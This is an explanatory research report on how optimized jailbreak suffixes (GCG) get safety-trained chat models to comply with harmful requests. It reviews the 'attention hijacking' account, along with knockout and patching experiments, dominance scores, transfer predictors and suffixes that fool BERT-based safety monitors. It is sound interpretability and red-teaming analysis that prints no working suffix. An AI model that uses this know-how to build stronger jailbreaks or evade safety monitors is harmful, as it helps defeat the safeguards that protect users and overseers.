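# Attention hijacking by optimized jailbreak suffixes, and whether a model's values could stop it

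## How a chat model reads a prompt, and what an optimized suffix changes

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text, usually gibberish, found by automated search. Appending it to a harmful request makes a safety-trained language model more likely to comply. Attention hijacking is one account of what the strongest suffixes do inside the model. According to this account, the suffix supplies most of what the model's attention mechanism delivers to the last few positions before the answer begins, and the harmful request supplies very little. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) proposes this account, based mainly on work with Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters.

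If the account is right, good values may not keep a model safe, because the model might have them without their ever affecting its response. Whether this follows depends on some details of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all chat models.

### Tokens and the chat template

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages are split into pieces more often. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a special token that ends the answer.

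Chat models, like models without chat training, continue a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, presents this as the main thing to understand about them. The conversation format comes from the chat template, a fixed set of formatting tokens that the software wraps around the user's words. A typical template puts a marker before the user's message to open the turn and two markers after it, one to close the turn and one to open the assistant's. Many developers also put a system prompt with general directions before the user's turn.

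The user controls only the message in the middle. The tokens after it are the same in every conversation with a given model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call them post-instruction tokens, but this report uses the plainer name "final template tokens". In a suffix attack, the model receives the instruction (the harmful request), the suffix and the final template tokens, in that order, and the answer starts right after them.

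### The residual stream

Inside the model every token position has its own running vector, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token in training. Each layer of the network then takes the vector as input and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any point it is simply the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for many pieces of information side by side, each along its own direction. (A direction is a particular combination of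 the entries. How far the vector extends along it can encode a single property of the text.)

A layer has two parts. One is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), also called the feedforward network, which has access to only one position at a time. It passes the vector at that position through two matrices, with a nonlinear step in between, and adds the result back at the same position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of this step, in which the first matrix holds pattern detectors and the second holds the vectors that the layer adds when a detector fires.

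The other part is attention, the only component that takes in information from other tokens, according to the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook. A mask gives every later token a weight of zero, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

The model predicts the first token of its answer from the final layer's vector at the last position. That position holds a template token, which is the same in every conversation. So if the first token of the answer depends on the user's request, attention must have carried information about the request to that position, directly or in several steps.

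Because the instruction comes before the suffix, the mask prevents the suffix from changing the vectors at the instruction's positions in any layer, unless a token straddles the boundary between the two. If those vectors encode that the request is dangerous, that information remains intact, and the suffix can change only what later positions take from it.

### Routing and content

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the position it is updating, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and each earlier one. The dot product of the query with a token's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, is that token's attention logit, a score for how well the query and key match. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive weights that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power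 of each logit and dividing by the total. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, and an output matrix converts the sum into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

Written compactly, with *x*ⱼ for the residual stream at token *j*, the head's output at position *i* is

output*ᵢ* = Σ (over *j* ≤ *i*) *aᵢⱼ* · (*x*ⱼ *W*),

where *W* combines the value matrix and the output matrix. The weight *aᵢⱼ* is the routing: how much attention position *i* gives to token *j*. The vector *x*ⱼ*W* is the content: what token *j* passes on, before the weight scales it. Queries and keys determine the first, values the second. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. They give a homely example from very small models. Suppose one head makes "mind" likelier after "keep … in" and "bay" likelier after "keep … at". The content that "keep" passes on favours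 both endings, and it is the same content whichever later word attends to it. So the head must also make "keep … in bay" likelier, which nobody wants.

Now take a head at the last position of an attacked prompt, and pretend that it has only two tokens to draw on, one from the instruction and one from the suffix. Each has a logit of 2. The weights are

*e*² / (*e*² + *e*²) = 0.50

for each of them. Swap in a different suffix token whose key fits the query better, so that its logit is 5. The instruction's weight becomes

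*e*² / (*e*² + *e*⁵) ≈ 0.05

and the suffix token gets the other 0.95. The instruction's logit is still 2. Its key, its value and its whole residual stream are what they were before. It has lost nine tenths of its weight only because the weights have to add up to one.

Suppose the instruction's content measures 10 units along a direction that later layers turn into a refusal, and the suffix's content measures zero. With equal weights, the head writes 5 units along that direction into the last position. After the swap, it writes about 0.5.

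A suffix could also reach the same result another way. If both weights stay at 0.50 and the suffix's content measures −9 units along that direction, the head writes 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 9, which is again 0.5. The instruction keeps its full share of attention, but the suffix cancels most of what it contributes. Someone who looks only at the head's output cannot tell this cancellation from a takeover by routing. The difference matters because a defence that trims unusually large attention weights would fix the takeover but miss the cancellation.

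The weights alone can mislead too. Ferrando and colleagues warn that attention weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. If the instruction's vector were twenty times as large as the suffix's, the two would contribute about equally even with a weight of only 0.05 on the instruction. An instruction can also get a low weight simply because the suffix is long. If twenty suffix tokens and a single instruction token all have a logit of 2, the instruction token gets 1/21 of the attention, or about 0.05, even though the suffix tokens match the query no better than it does. Any long enough piece of added text might have this effect. A low weight on the instruction is therefore evidence of a takeover only if harmless suffixes of similar length leave the instruction with a higher weight.

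The example holds the query fixed, but in a real model with many layers, the query at the last position comes from a residual stream to which earlier heads have already added material from the suffix. Elhage and colleagues use the term Q-composition for this effect of one head's output on a later head's query. Content that the suffix delivers in an early layer can therefore change the routing in later layers, and can lower the instruction's logit as well as raise the suffix's. The instruction's keys still cannot change, for the reason already given. The split between routing and content is thus exact within one head but only approximate across the network. Elhage and colleagues worked out this split on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, though the equations for a single head are the same in large models.

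The final template tokens can still receive information about the instruction when their attention weight on it is low. The suffix tokens come after the instruction and can attend to it, so they may pass on some information about what the user wants. Once the model starts answering, each new position can also attend to the instruction directly. This is presumably how a hijacked model can give a relevant answer even though the final template tokens received little information directly from the instruction.

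### GCG, attack success and universality

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the method that produced most of the suffixes researchers have studied. GCG uses a model's weights to search for a suffix automatically, so it needs a model whose weights are available. Some of the suffixes work on many requests, and in 2023 some also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have. Up to 84% of attempts succeeded on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 2.1% on Claude.

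Those models and figures are now out of date, but the general approach is still in use. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models with between 3 and 235 billion parameters, lists gradient-based search, roleplay and prompt injection among the main ways of eliciting unaligned behaviour from modern models.

Two rates describe how well suffixes work. The attack success rate is the fraction of attacked prompts that a grader judges to have produced a harmful answer. Universality is the fraction of harmful instructions on which a single suffix succeeds. Suppose a hundred suffixes, each tried on the same set of instructions, have an attack success rate of 20%. Each suffix might work on a fifth of the instructions, or twenty suffixes might work on all of them and eighty on none. Only in the second case are there highly universal suffixes to explain.

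A suffix optimized on one harmful instruction usually works on some others, but not on all of them. Ben-Tov and colleagues produced 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2, each targeting a single harmful instruction, and paired each suffix with 741 harmful instructions, which made nearly 900,000 attacked prompts. Most of the suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest succeeded on 20 to 60%. How widely such suffixes work also depends on the model. In a smaller set of runs, single-target suffixes succeeded on an average of about 11% of instructions on Gemma 2, 2% on Llama 3.1 and 35% on Qwen 2.5.

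Both rates depend on the grader. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a trained classifier that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it is. They counted 0.65 and above as a success, 0.35 and below as a failure, and the rest as borderline. A cruder method is searching the answer for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology. Arditi and colleagues used this method but paired it with a separate classifier for harmful content, because an answer with none of these phrases may still be incoherent or harmless. Some answers also open with agreement and then decline, and a grader that checked only the opening words would score those as successes.

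### The question about values

A suffix that works on half of several hundred varied requests must act on something the prompts share, rather than on the details of any one request. The final template tokens are an obvious candidate, because they are the same in every prompt and the model starts its answer from them. If the suffix takes over attention at those positions, that would explain why it works on such different requests.

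It would also explain how a model could comply without any change in its values. Here, "values" means any internal states that encode what the model treats as good, bad or permitted, and that can affect its behaviour. These may or may not include the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream on which refusal depends in the models that Arditi and colleagues tested. Either way, the model could still represent the request as harmful at the instruction's positions, yet start to comply because too little of that information reaches the position where the answer begins. If so, training better values into the model might do nothing to stop this attack.

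A suffix that works by redirecting attention may not bypass the model's values. Queries and keys are computed from the same residual stream as everything else, using weights shaped by the same training. Training that changes what a model values may therefore also change where it attends. The model also generates its answer over many tokens, and it can attend to the instruction again at each one.

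## Finding the path through which the suffix acts

An adversarial suffix can directly affect an answer in two ways. The final template tokens can attend to it, and so can the tokens of the answer. To find out which matters, Ben-Tov and colleagues divided each attacked prompt into parts, cut the connection between one part and another, and checked whether the attack still worked. They also ran the reverse test, copying the model's internal state at a few positions from a successful attack into a run where the model had not complied.

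The cut tests whether a connection is necessary for the attack, and the transplant tests whether it is sufficient. Both tests pointed to the connection from the suffix to the final template tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism built on this connection "shallow" and "critical" in the abstract of the version published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. The description is fair, but each test shows somewhat less than it seems to.

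### The parts of the prompt and the data

The four parts are the instruction, the suffix, the final template tokens and the answer. The model predicts the first answer token at the last template position, so the suffix can influence that token only through the final template tokens. From the second token on, the suffix can also influence the answer directly, because the first answer token is then part of the text and its position can attend to the suffix.

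The attacked prompts come from the collection of 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful instructions on Gemma 2. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran 300 GCG searches and kept strings from intermediate steps of each search as well as its final result, which gave them weak suffixes to compare with strong ones. GCG changes a suffix a little at a time, so strings from the same search can have much in common, and the collection is closer to 300 independent cases than 1,200.

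Suffixes also differ in how much evidence they provide, because we can test whether a cut makes an attack fail only if the attack succeeds without the cut. A suffix that succeeds on 2% of the 741 instructions provides about 15 attacks to test, while one that succeeds on 60% provides about 445. Results for a single weak suffix are therefore noisy, and any average over all successful attacks mostly reflects the strong suffixes.

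The study ran the cuts and transplants only on Gemma 2, so the evidence about the path comes from one small model. Its checks on Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) tested other things, such as how widely suffixes work. Promptfoo's *Universal Suffix Attention Hijack*, an entry in a security company's catalogue of attacks, lists two more sizes of Qwen 2.5 for the paper (0.5 and 32 billion) but does not connect them with the cuts or transplants.

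### Cutting the path

The method for cutting a path is attention knockout, which Geva had used with other colleagues in 2023 to trace how language models recall facts. The experimenter chooses a group of tokens and sets the attention logits from chosen later positions to those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, the resulting attention weights are zero. The rest of the model runs as usual.

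The flip rate measures how well cutting the path works. It is the fraction of successful attacks that fail after the cut. If a suffix succeeds on 200 instructions and only 6 of those attacks still succeed after the cut, the flip rate is 194/200, or 0.97. When Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the path from the suffix to the final template tokens, nearly every previously successful attack failed.

This result is largely to be expected if the cut applies in every layer and at every final template token. These tokens can then draw only on each other and on what comes before the suffix, which the causal mask keeps the suffix from changing. Their vectors are therefore almost the same as if the user had sent the harmful request without the suffix. The one difference is that they sit further from the instruction, by the length of the suffix, and attention is sensitive to distance. A safety-trained model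 usually refuses the bare request, so it will start to refuse here too, whatever the suffix does by other routes.

The architecture thus guarantees much of the result, but not all of it. The answer tokens can still attend to the suffix, so the model could in principle begin with an apology and then comply. This almost never happened, but that also has a simple explanation, since a model that has just written an apology is likely to continue with the refusal that normally follows one.

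Ben-Tov and colleagues ran two controls relevant to this explanation. They repeated the cut while forcing the opening tokens of the answer, and again on answers that had already begun affirmatively. Even then, for most suffixes, the cut made more than 60% of previously successful attacks fail (a flip rate above 0.6).

This is better evidence than the headline result. An affirmative opening helps an attacker considerably, since safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. The answer tokens could also still attend to the suffix. If the final template tokens only determined the opening words, supplying those words should have rescued nearly all the attacks. Most still failed, so the final template tokens must also affect the later part of the answer, which they can do because each new answer token attends to them.

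The attacks that still worked after the cut are harder to interpret. The suffix may have acted directly on the answer tokens, or the affirmative opening may have been enough by itself. One could tell these apart by giving the model the request with the same opening but no suffix. If it complied just as often, the direct path from the suffix to the answer would be contributing nothing.

### What a cut does to everything else

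Knocking out attention to the suffix also increases attention to the remaining tokens, because the weights in each head must add up to one. If the suffix had a share *s* of the attention, every other weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which is 20 when *s* is 0.95.

In the earlier toy example of a takeover by routing, the head wrote only about 0.5 units along the direction that leads to refusal. Knocking out its attention to the suffix gave the instruction all the attention and raised the output twentyfold, to 10 units, even though the suffix had delivered nothing along that direction. The size of this effect therefore does not show that the suffix had been delivering a signal that made later layers comply.

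Ben-Tov and colleagues also describe a variant that scales down the suffix's contribution after the softmax. The other attention weights stay the same, so no attention passes to other tokens. In the toy example, the head still writes 0.5 units after the suffix's contribution is removed this way, because the suffix has already drawn attention away from the instruction.

Either kind of cut can also put the model in a state that it never reaches in ordinary use. After the knockout, the answer tokens attend both to the suffix and to final template tokens that contain no information from it. If the answer has a forced opening, it may begin with agreement while the template tokens' activations favor a refusal, a combination that no training text produced. The model might then write nonsense, which would count as a flip because the grader scores answers on usefulness as well as harmfulness.

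A high flip rate is stronger evidence if the failed attacks produce coherent refusals. It also helps to make the same cut on harmless requests followed by harmless text of the same length. If the model still answers those normally, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the failed attacks.

Smaller interventions keep the model closer to its normal state. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) intervened on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention from later positions than most tokens do. Punctuation and the marker at the start of a text are common examples, and tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too. Strengthening the influence of these suffix tokens raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered attack success by up to 84%. These changes are relative, so a 276% rise would take a success rate from 20% to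 about 75%, and an 84% fall would take a rate from 50% to 8%.

The effect runs in both directions, which is important evidence. Damage to the model could explain why an attack fails after a cut, but it is unlikely to explain why an attack works better when the suffix has more influence. However, the finding does not show that the suffix acts specifically through the final template tokens, since every position after the suffix can attend to a sink.

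### Transplanting the state

Activation patching uses two runs of the same model, one in which it complied and one in which it did not. The experimenter records the model's activations (its intermediate vectors) at chosen positions in the first run and substitutes them for the corresponding activations in the second. If the model now complies, the substituted activations contained whatever made the difference.

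The final template tokens suit this method well because they are the same in every prompt, so each position in one run has an exact counterpart in the other. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested 300 matched pairs and found that patching only these tokens restored most of the jailbreaks. Sample size is a minor concern because, with 300 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error on a proportion is at most about six percentage points, though it would be wider if many pairs shared a suffix.

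Here too, the architecture guarantees part of the outcome. A transplant that replaces everything at the last template position, up to the final layer, must reproduce the first token of the successful answer, whatever the attack's mechanism. Replacing only the attention outputs, but in every layer, has the same effect, because the template tokens start from identical embeddings and the MLPs work on one position at a time. Once the attention outputs match, everything else at those positions matches too.

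The architecture does not determine the rest of the answer. After the first token, the model writes in the context of the failed prompt. Its answer tokens can attend to every part of that prompt, but not to the suffix positions of the successful run. In most pairs the model still went on to give a harmful answer, so the successful suffix's effect on the final template tokens, before the answer began, was enough to produce one.

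The transplant and the knockout controls together are good evidence that the final template tokens carry something that matters beyond the answer's opening words, though neither result is conclusive alone. When the transplant gave the template tokens the suffix's influence, most of the jailbreaks came back. The affirmative first token that the transplant produces could explain this by itself, if the model merely continues in the same vein, but the knockout controls make that unlikely as a general explanation. In those controls, the answer began affirmatively but the template tokens lacked the suffix's influence, and most of the attacks failed.

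The transplant is sufficient only when the prompt contains a harmful instruction, because the model needs that instruction to know what to write about. The transplanted vectors also contain everything that reached the final template tokens, including whatever came from the instruction, so the result does not show that the suffix's direct contribution to those tokens was enough.

### Routing or content?

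Patching moves a head's finished output, so even a perfect transplant does not show whether the suffix took attention away from the instruction or cancelled what the instruction contributed. The word "hijacking" suggests the former.

The toy head shows which interventions can distinguish takeover from cancellation. The instruction's content is 10 throughout. In the takeover, the suffix has a weight of 0.95 and content of zero. In the cancellation, the instruction and the suffix each have a weight of 0.5, and the suffix's content is −9. The failed run used for the transplants has equal weights and a suffix with content of zero, so its head writes 5 units. The table gives the head's output along the direction that leads to refusal, so a low number favours the attack.

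| Intervention | Takeover by routing | Cancellation by content |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (the attack succeeds) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Knockout before the softmax | 10 | 10 |
| Suffix's contribution removed after the softmax | 0.5 | 5 |
| Whole output transplanted into the failed run | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the weights transplanted | 0.5 | 5 |
| Only the contents transplanted | 5 | 0.5 |

Knockout and whole-output patching give the same numbers in both columns, so only the other three interventions can distinguish the two mechanisms. The contrast would be less clear in a real model, because content that arrives in an early layer changes the queries in later ones.

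*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) examined how GCG suffixes fool four classifiers from the BERT family, which label a text instead of continuing it. Patching individual components showed that a signal first forms in the early MLPs at the suffix's own positions, then spreads to other positions through the suffix tokens' attention keys. Suffixes from independent searches relied on the same small set of MLP neurons.

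If chat models work similarly, routing would be only the later half of the mechanism. The suffix would attract attention because of something the MLPs had already computed, so a description of attention alone would leave out the start of the takeover. One important difference is that BERT-style classifiers have no mask over later tokens, so a suffix can change the vectors at the instruction's positions, which it cannot do in a chat model. Ben-Tov and colleagues do not establish what part the MLPs play in Gemma 2, or which directions in the residual stream the suffix acts on. Their dominance score measures how much of an attention layer's output comes from the suffix, but it combines weights and contents in a single number.

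## Measuring how far the suffix takes over

The cuts and transplants show that the suffix acts through the final template tokens, but not how much of what those tokens receive comes from the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this with a dominance score, which combines the attention weights on the suffix with the vectors those weights multiply. The weights alone are not enough, because a token with a large weight may pass on very little. GCG suffixes have higher dominance scores than other kinds of added text, and the GCG suffixes with the highest scores tend to work on the most instructions.

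### Large weights on small vectors

In real models, the tokens that attract the most attention often contribute the least. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed this for BERT, a language model from 2018, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through it and recorded each token's attention weight in each head, along with the length of the vector that the weight multiplies. The separator token in BERT's input format gets very large weights, but its vectors are short and tend to be shortest where its weights are largest. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator token and −0.06 for ordinary words. (A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.)

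This arrangement plausibly lets a head effectively do nothing when it has nothing useful to collect. The softmax forces the weights to add up to one, so the head must still attend to something, but attending to a token that passes on almost nothing has little effect. Earlier researchers suggested this explanation after noticing that changing the weights on the separator did not affect BERT's predictions, and the short vectors support it.

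Modern models do something similar with the first token of the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that in about 99% of the heads of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. Chat training barely changes this figure. Yet the first token's value vectors are much shorter than other tokens', at least in the version without chat training, the one they measured. So the first token of an attacked prompt probably gets much of the attention whatever the suffix is, and anyone who looked only at the attention weights would take it for a major influence on the answer.

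The same mistake is possible with the suffix, whose tokens also tend to become attention sinks. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, note that a sink can dominate a head's output if its value vector is long but has little effect if it is short. They trained a classifier to detect false answers from attention weights alone, and it relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors. A large weight on the suffix could therefore mean either that the suffix supplies most of what the template tokens receive, or that many heads are idle and their attention happens to fall on the suffix.

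Attention weights can also understate a suffix's contribution. In BERT, rare words pass on longer vectors than common words do, although they get no more attention. Kobayashi and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and the length of its vector. GCG suffixes consist largely of odd fragments, many of them rare. If the same holds for rare tokens in small chat models, a suffix could contribute more than its weights indicate.

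### Deriving the dominance score

The score starts from the formula for a single head, whose output is the sum over tokens of weight times content. An attention layer adds up the outputs of all its heads. Since the whole thing is one large sum, it can be sorted by token instead of by head:

*cⱼ* = Σ (over heads *h*) *aᵢⱼ*⁽ʰ⁾ · (*x*ⱼ *W*⁽ʰ⁾)

Here *cⱼ* is everything that token *j* contributes to position *i* in this layer. The sum of *cⱼ* over all tokens is the layer's output, *y*. Kobayashi and colleagues set out this rearrangement for BERT. It is exact because, once the model has computed the attention weights, the rest of the layer only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds.

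The next step is to add up *cⱼ* within each group of tokens, which gives one vector for the suffix, one for the instruction and one for the template. The groups must cover every token that position *i* can attend to, including the formatting tokens at the start of the prompt, so that their vectors add up to *y*.

The next step is to turn each group's vector into a number. Kobayashi and colleagues used its length, but length ignores direction. If one group contributes (5, 0) and another contributes (−5, 0), both vectors are long, but they sum to zero. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) also argues that direction matters, and scores each token by how close its vector is to the layer's output.

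Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, had a simpler solution. They wanted a measure that would depend both on whether a component points the same way as the total and on how large it is beside the total, and they chose a normalized dot product. Applied to a group of tokens *S* with the vector *c*ₛ, it is the dominance score:

*D*(*S*) = (*c*ₛ · *y*) / (*y* · *y*)

Geometrically, this is the length of the projection of the group's vector onto *y*, as a fraction of the length of *y*. The groups' scores add up to 1 because the vectors *c*ₛ add up to *y*, so the numerators add up to *y* · *y*.

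In a two-dimensional example, the suffix contributes (3, 1), the instruction (0.2, 0.6) and the template (0.8, 0.4). Their sum is the output *y* = (4, 2), and *y* · *y* = 16 + 4 = 20.

| Group | Contribution | Length | Dot product with (4, 2) | Dominance score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 12 + 2 = 14 | 0.70 |
| Instruction | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.63 | 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 | 0.10 |
| Template | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 | 3.2 + 0.8 = 4 | 0.20 |

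The suffix supplies 70% of the output, measured along the output's direction. Lengths alone would give similar shares here (67%, 13% and 19% of the three vectors' summed lengths), because all three vectors point in roughly the same direction.

### What a high or low score means

The score needs more care when the vectors point in different directions. Adding a second dimension to the earlier toy head shows why. The first number is still the amount along the direction that leads to refusal, and the second stands for everything else the head writes.

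| Case | Instruction | Suffix | Output | Instruction's score | Suffix's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Takeover by routing | (0.5, 0) | (0, 6) | (0.5, 6) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Cancellation by content | (5, 0) | (−4.5, 6) | (0.5, 6) | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Takeover by an empty suffix | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the cancellation case, the instruction keeps half of the attention and delivers ten times as much as in the takeover by routing. Its score is still only 0.07, because most of what it delivers is canceled out. A high score for the suffix therefore shows that the output consists mostly of the suffix's contribution, but not whether this is because the suffix drew attention away from the instruction.

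The last row shows a case that the dominance score misses. The suffix draws 95% of the attention but contributes nothing, as an extreme sink would. The refusal signal is as weak as in the other two cases, yet the suffix scores 0 and the instruction scores 1, because the score measures each part's share of the total contribution, however small that total is. When a successful suffix scores low, researchers should therefore also compare the length of the instruction's contribution with its length in the same prompt without the suffix.

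Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the suffix in the cancellation example wrote nothing in the second dimension, the output would be (0.5, 0), and the scores would be 10 for the instruction and −9 for the suffix. These still add up to 1, but it no longer helps much to call them shares. An average over many prompts can hide a few such values.

The score also does not predict what would happen without the suffix. Mickus and colleagues warn that the terms in their decomposition are not independent, and the same is true here. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting the suffix's vector leaves (1, 1), but deleting the suffix from the prompt would leave a different vector, because the attention the suffix received would go to the remaining tokens.

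*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces Value Zeroing, an alternative that does intervene. The method sets a token's value vector to zero, leaves the queries and keys alone, and measures how much the representation at another position changes. This is close to removing the suffix's contribution after the softmax. It also misses the empty suffix, because that suffix's value vector is already zero.

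A large share of the attention output may also be a small share of the residual stream. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compared how much an attention block brings in from other tokens with how much it preserves of the token's own vector, and found that in models like BERT the part from other tokens was considerably less than half. Mickus and colleagues found that attention's share of BERT's vectors never averaged more than 0.3 in any layer, while the MLPs accounted for 0.4 or more in most layers. These figures may not carry over to chat models, but they are a reason not to read a dominance score of 0.70 as 70% of the residual stream at that position. The cuts and transplants, rather than the size of the score, provide the evidence that the suffix's contribution matters for the answer.

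### GCG suffixes and other added text

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared six kinds of suffix on 30 harmful instructions. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the attention output as the other kinds, which included handwritten jailbreaks.

GCG suffixes probably score high because of something about the particular tokens that the search finds, rather than because of their length. Handwritten jailbreaks tend to be longer, yet they contributed less. This gap also suggests that handwritten jailbreaks, when they succeed, depend less on dominating the attention output.

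A factor of 1.5 is large for a share of a fixed total. If a handwritten jailbreak had a dominance score of 0.4, a GCG suffix with 1.5 times that score would have 0.6, and the share left for the instruction and the template would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also show how the shares change from layer to layer in one attacked prompt. The instruction's contribution fades after about layer 7, and the suffix dominates after about layer 15. The Gemma 2 model they used has 26 layers, so the suffix dominates for roughly the last 40% of the network.

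The eight layers in between complicate the idea that the suffix pushes the instruction out. In those layers the instruction already contributes little and the suffix does not yet dominate, so a good part of the output must come from the template tokens, the only other group. Perhaps the suffix causes the instruction to fade by influencing queries in early layers. But the instruction might fade in an ordinary prompt too, because the final template tokens could collect what they need from it in the first few layers and then mostly attend to one another. A plot of the same instruction without a suffix, or with a harmless one, would help to decide. If the instruction faded just as early there, the suffix would not be the cause of its low share in the attacked prompt, and only the suffix's later dominance would need explaining.

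The model may still have the instruction's information after its contribution fades. The dominance score measures only what one layer adds, so a suffix could score close to 1 in every layer from 15 onward while the residual stream at the template positions still contains what the instruction contributed in the first seven layers.

### Hijacking strength and universality

If suffixes work by taking over attention, the more universal ones should take over more of it. To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged each suffix's dominance score in a given layer over many harmful instructions, and called this average its hijacking strength. The rank correlation between hijacking strength and universality was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 (interval 0.47 to 0.62) and 0.62 at layer 21 of Qwen 2.5 (interval 0.46 to 0.74).

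Both intervals are far from zero. The Gemma 2 interval is about as wide as one from 300 to 400 independent suffixes, and the Qwen 2.5 interval is about as wide as one from fewer than a hundred. The best layers in the two models are at almost the same relative depth, about three quarters of the way through each network. Such a match is unlikely to occur by chance, which makes it less likely that these layers look good partly because they were picked from dozens. In Gemma 2, layer 20 also falls within the range where the suffix dominated in the illustrated prompt.

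A correlation like this could arise even if hijacking didn't cause attacks to succeed. Suppose the template tokens draw more from the suffix whenever the model is about to comply, for whatever reason. Say the dominance score is 0.8 in every successful attack and 0.5 in every failed one, whichever suffix is used. A suffix that succeeds on 60% of instructions then has a hijacking strength of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, and one that succeeds on 2% has a strength of about 0.51. Hijacking strength would correlate perfectly with universality, but only because successes make up a larger share of a more universal suffix's average.

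Ben-Tov and colleagues could rule out this simple version of the objection because the relationship also holds among failed attacks. In the made-up case, every suffix would score 0.5 on its failures and the correlation would disappear. In the real data, universal suffixes took over more even on instructions where they failed. Hijacking therefore looks like a property of the suffix rather than a by-product of the model's compliance. A subtler version of the objection is still possible, since a strong suffix may come closer to succeeding when it fails than a weak one does. The result also shows that strong hijacking is not enough for success, because all of these attacks failed.

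The correlation between hijacking strength and universality may also come from how the suffixes were made. The Gemma 2 collection contains strings from both early and late in GCG searches, and the later ones are likely to be better in several respects at once. Hijacking strength and universality might therefore rise together during a search without one causing the other. The correlation cannot rule this out, but interventions can help. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes made to hijack more strongly were also more universal. They also found that suppressing the suffix's contribution lowers attack success, which further suggests that hijacking plays a causal role.

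### What the correlation leaves unexplained

The square of a rank correlation gives the fraction of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. This is 0.55² ≈ 0.30 for Gemma 2 and 0.62² ≈ 0.38 for Qwen 2.5, so hijacking strength leaves well over half of the variation in universality unexplained. If the two quantities have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, the stronger hijacker in a random pair of suffixes is also the more universal one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

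Some of the rest is noise, since weak suffixes have such similar success rates that their order depends partly on chance. But noise cannot explain all of it, because with 741 instructions the success rate of a strong suffix on Gemma 2 is accurate to within a few percentage points.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested which features predict whether a suffix works on a request it was not made for. They used four open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and for each model they made 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes in total. Similarity between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation, which fits the idea that suffixes act on something all prompts share.

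Three other features did better in a joint analysis:

- **How far the suffix moves the residual stream away from the refusal direction.** This was the strongest feature of the suffix in every model. With the other features at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen 2.5 and by about 3 in Llama 3.2.
- **How closely the request lines up with the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.** Requests that lined up less were easier to attack in three of the four models, and in Vicuna this mattered more than anything about the suffix.
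- **How far the suffix moves the residual stream in all other directions.** The effect was smaller and inconsistent. Once the analysis had accounted for the other features, larger shifts went with more success in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 and with less success in Vicuna and Llama 2.

These features and their interactions explained 69% of the variation in Qwen 2.5 but only 19% in Llama 3.2, so in some models they leave most of the variation unexplained.

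The second feature helps explain why a suffix that hijacks strongly still fails on some instructions. If a request starts out closely aligned with refusal, the model may still refuse it after the suffix has cut most of the signal. The feature cannot explain why one suffix is more universal than another, because Ben-Tov and colleagues tested all their suffixes on the same instructions.

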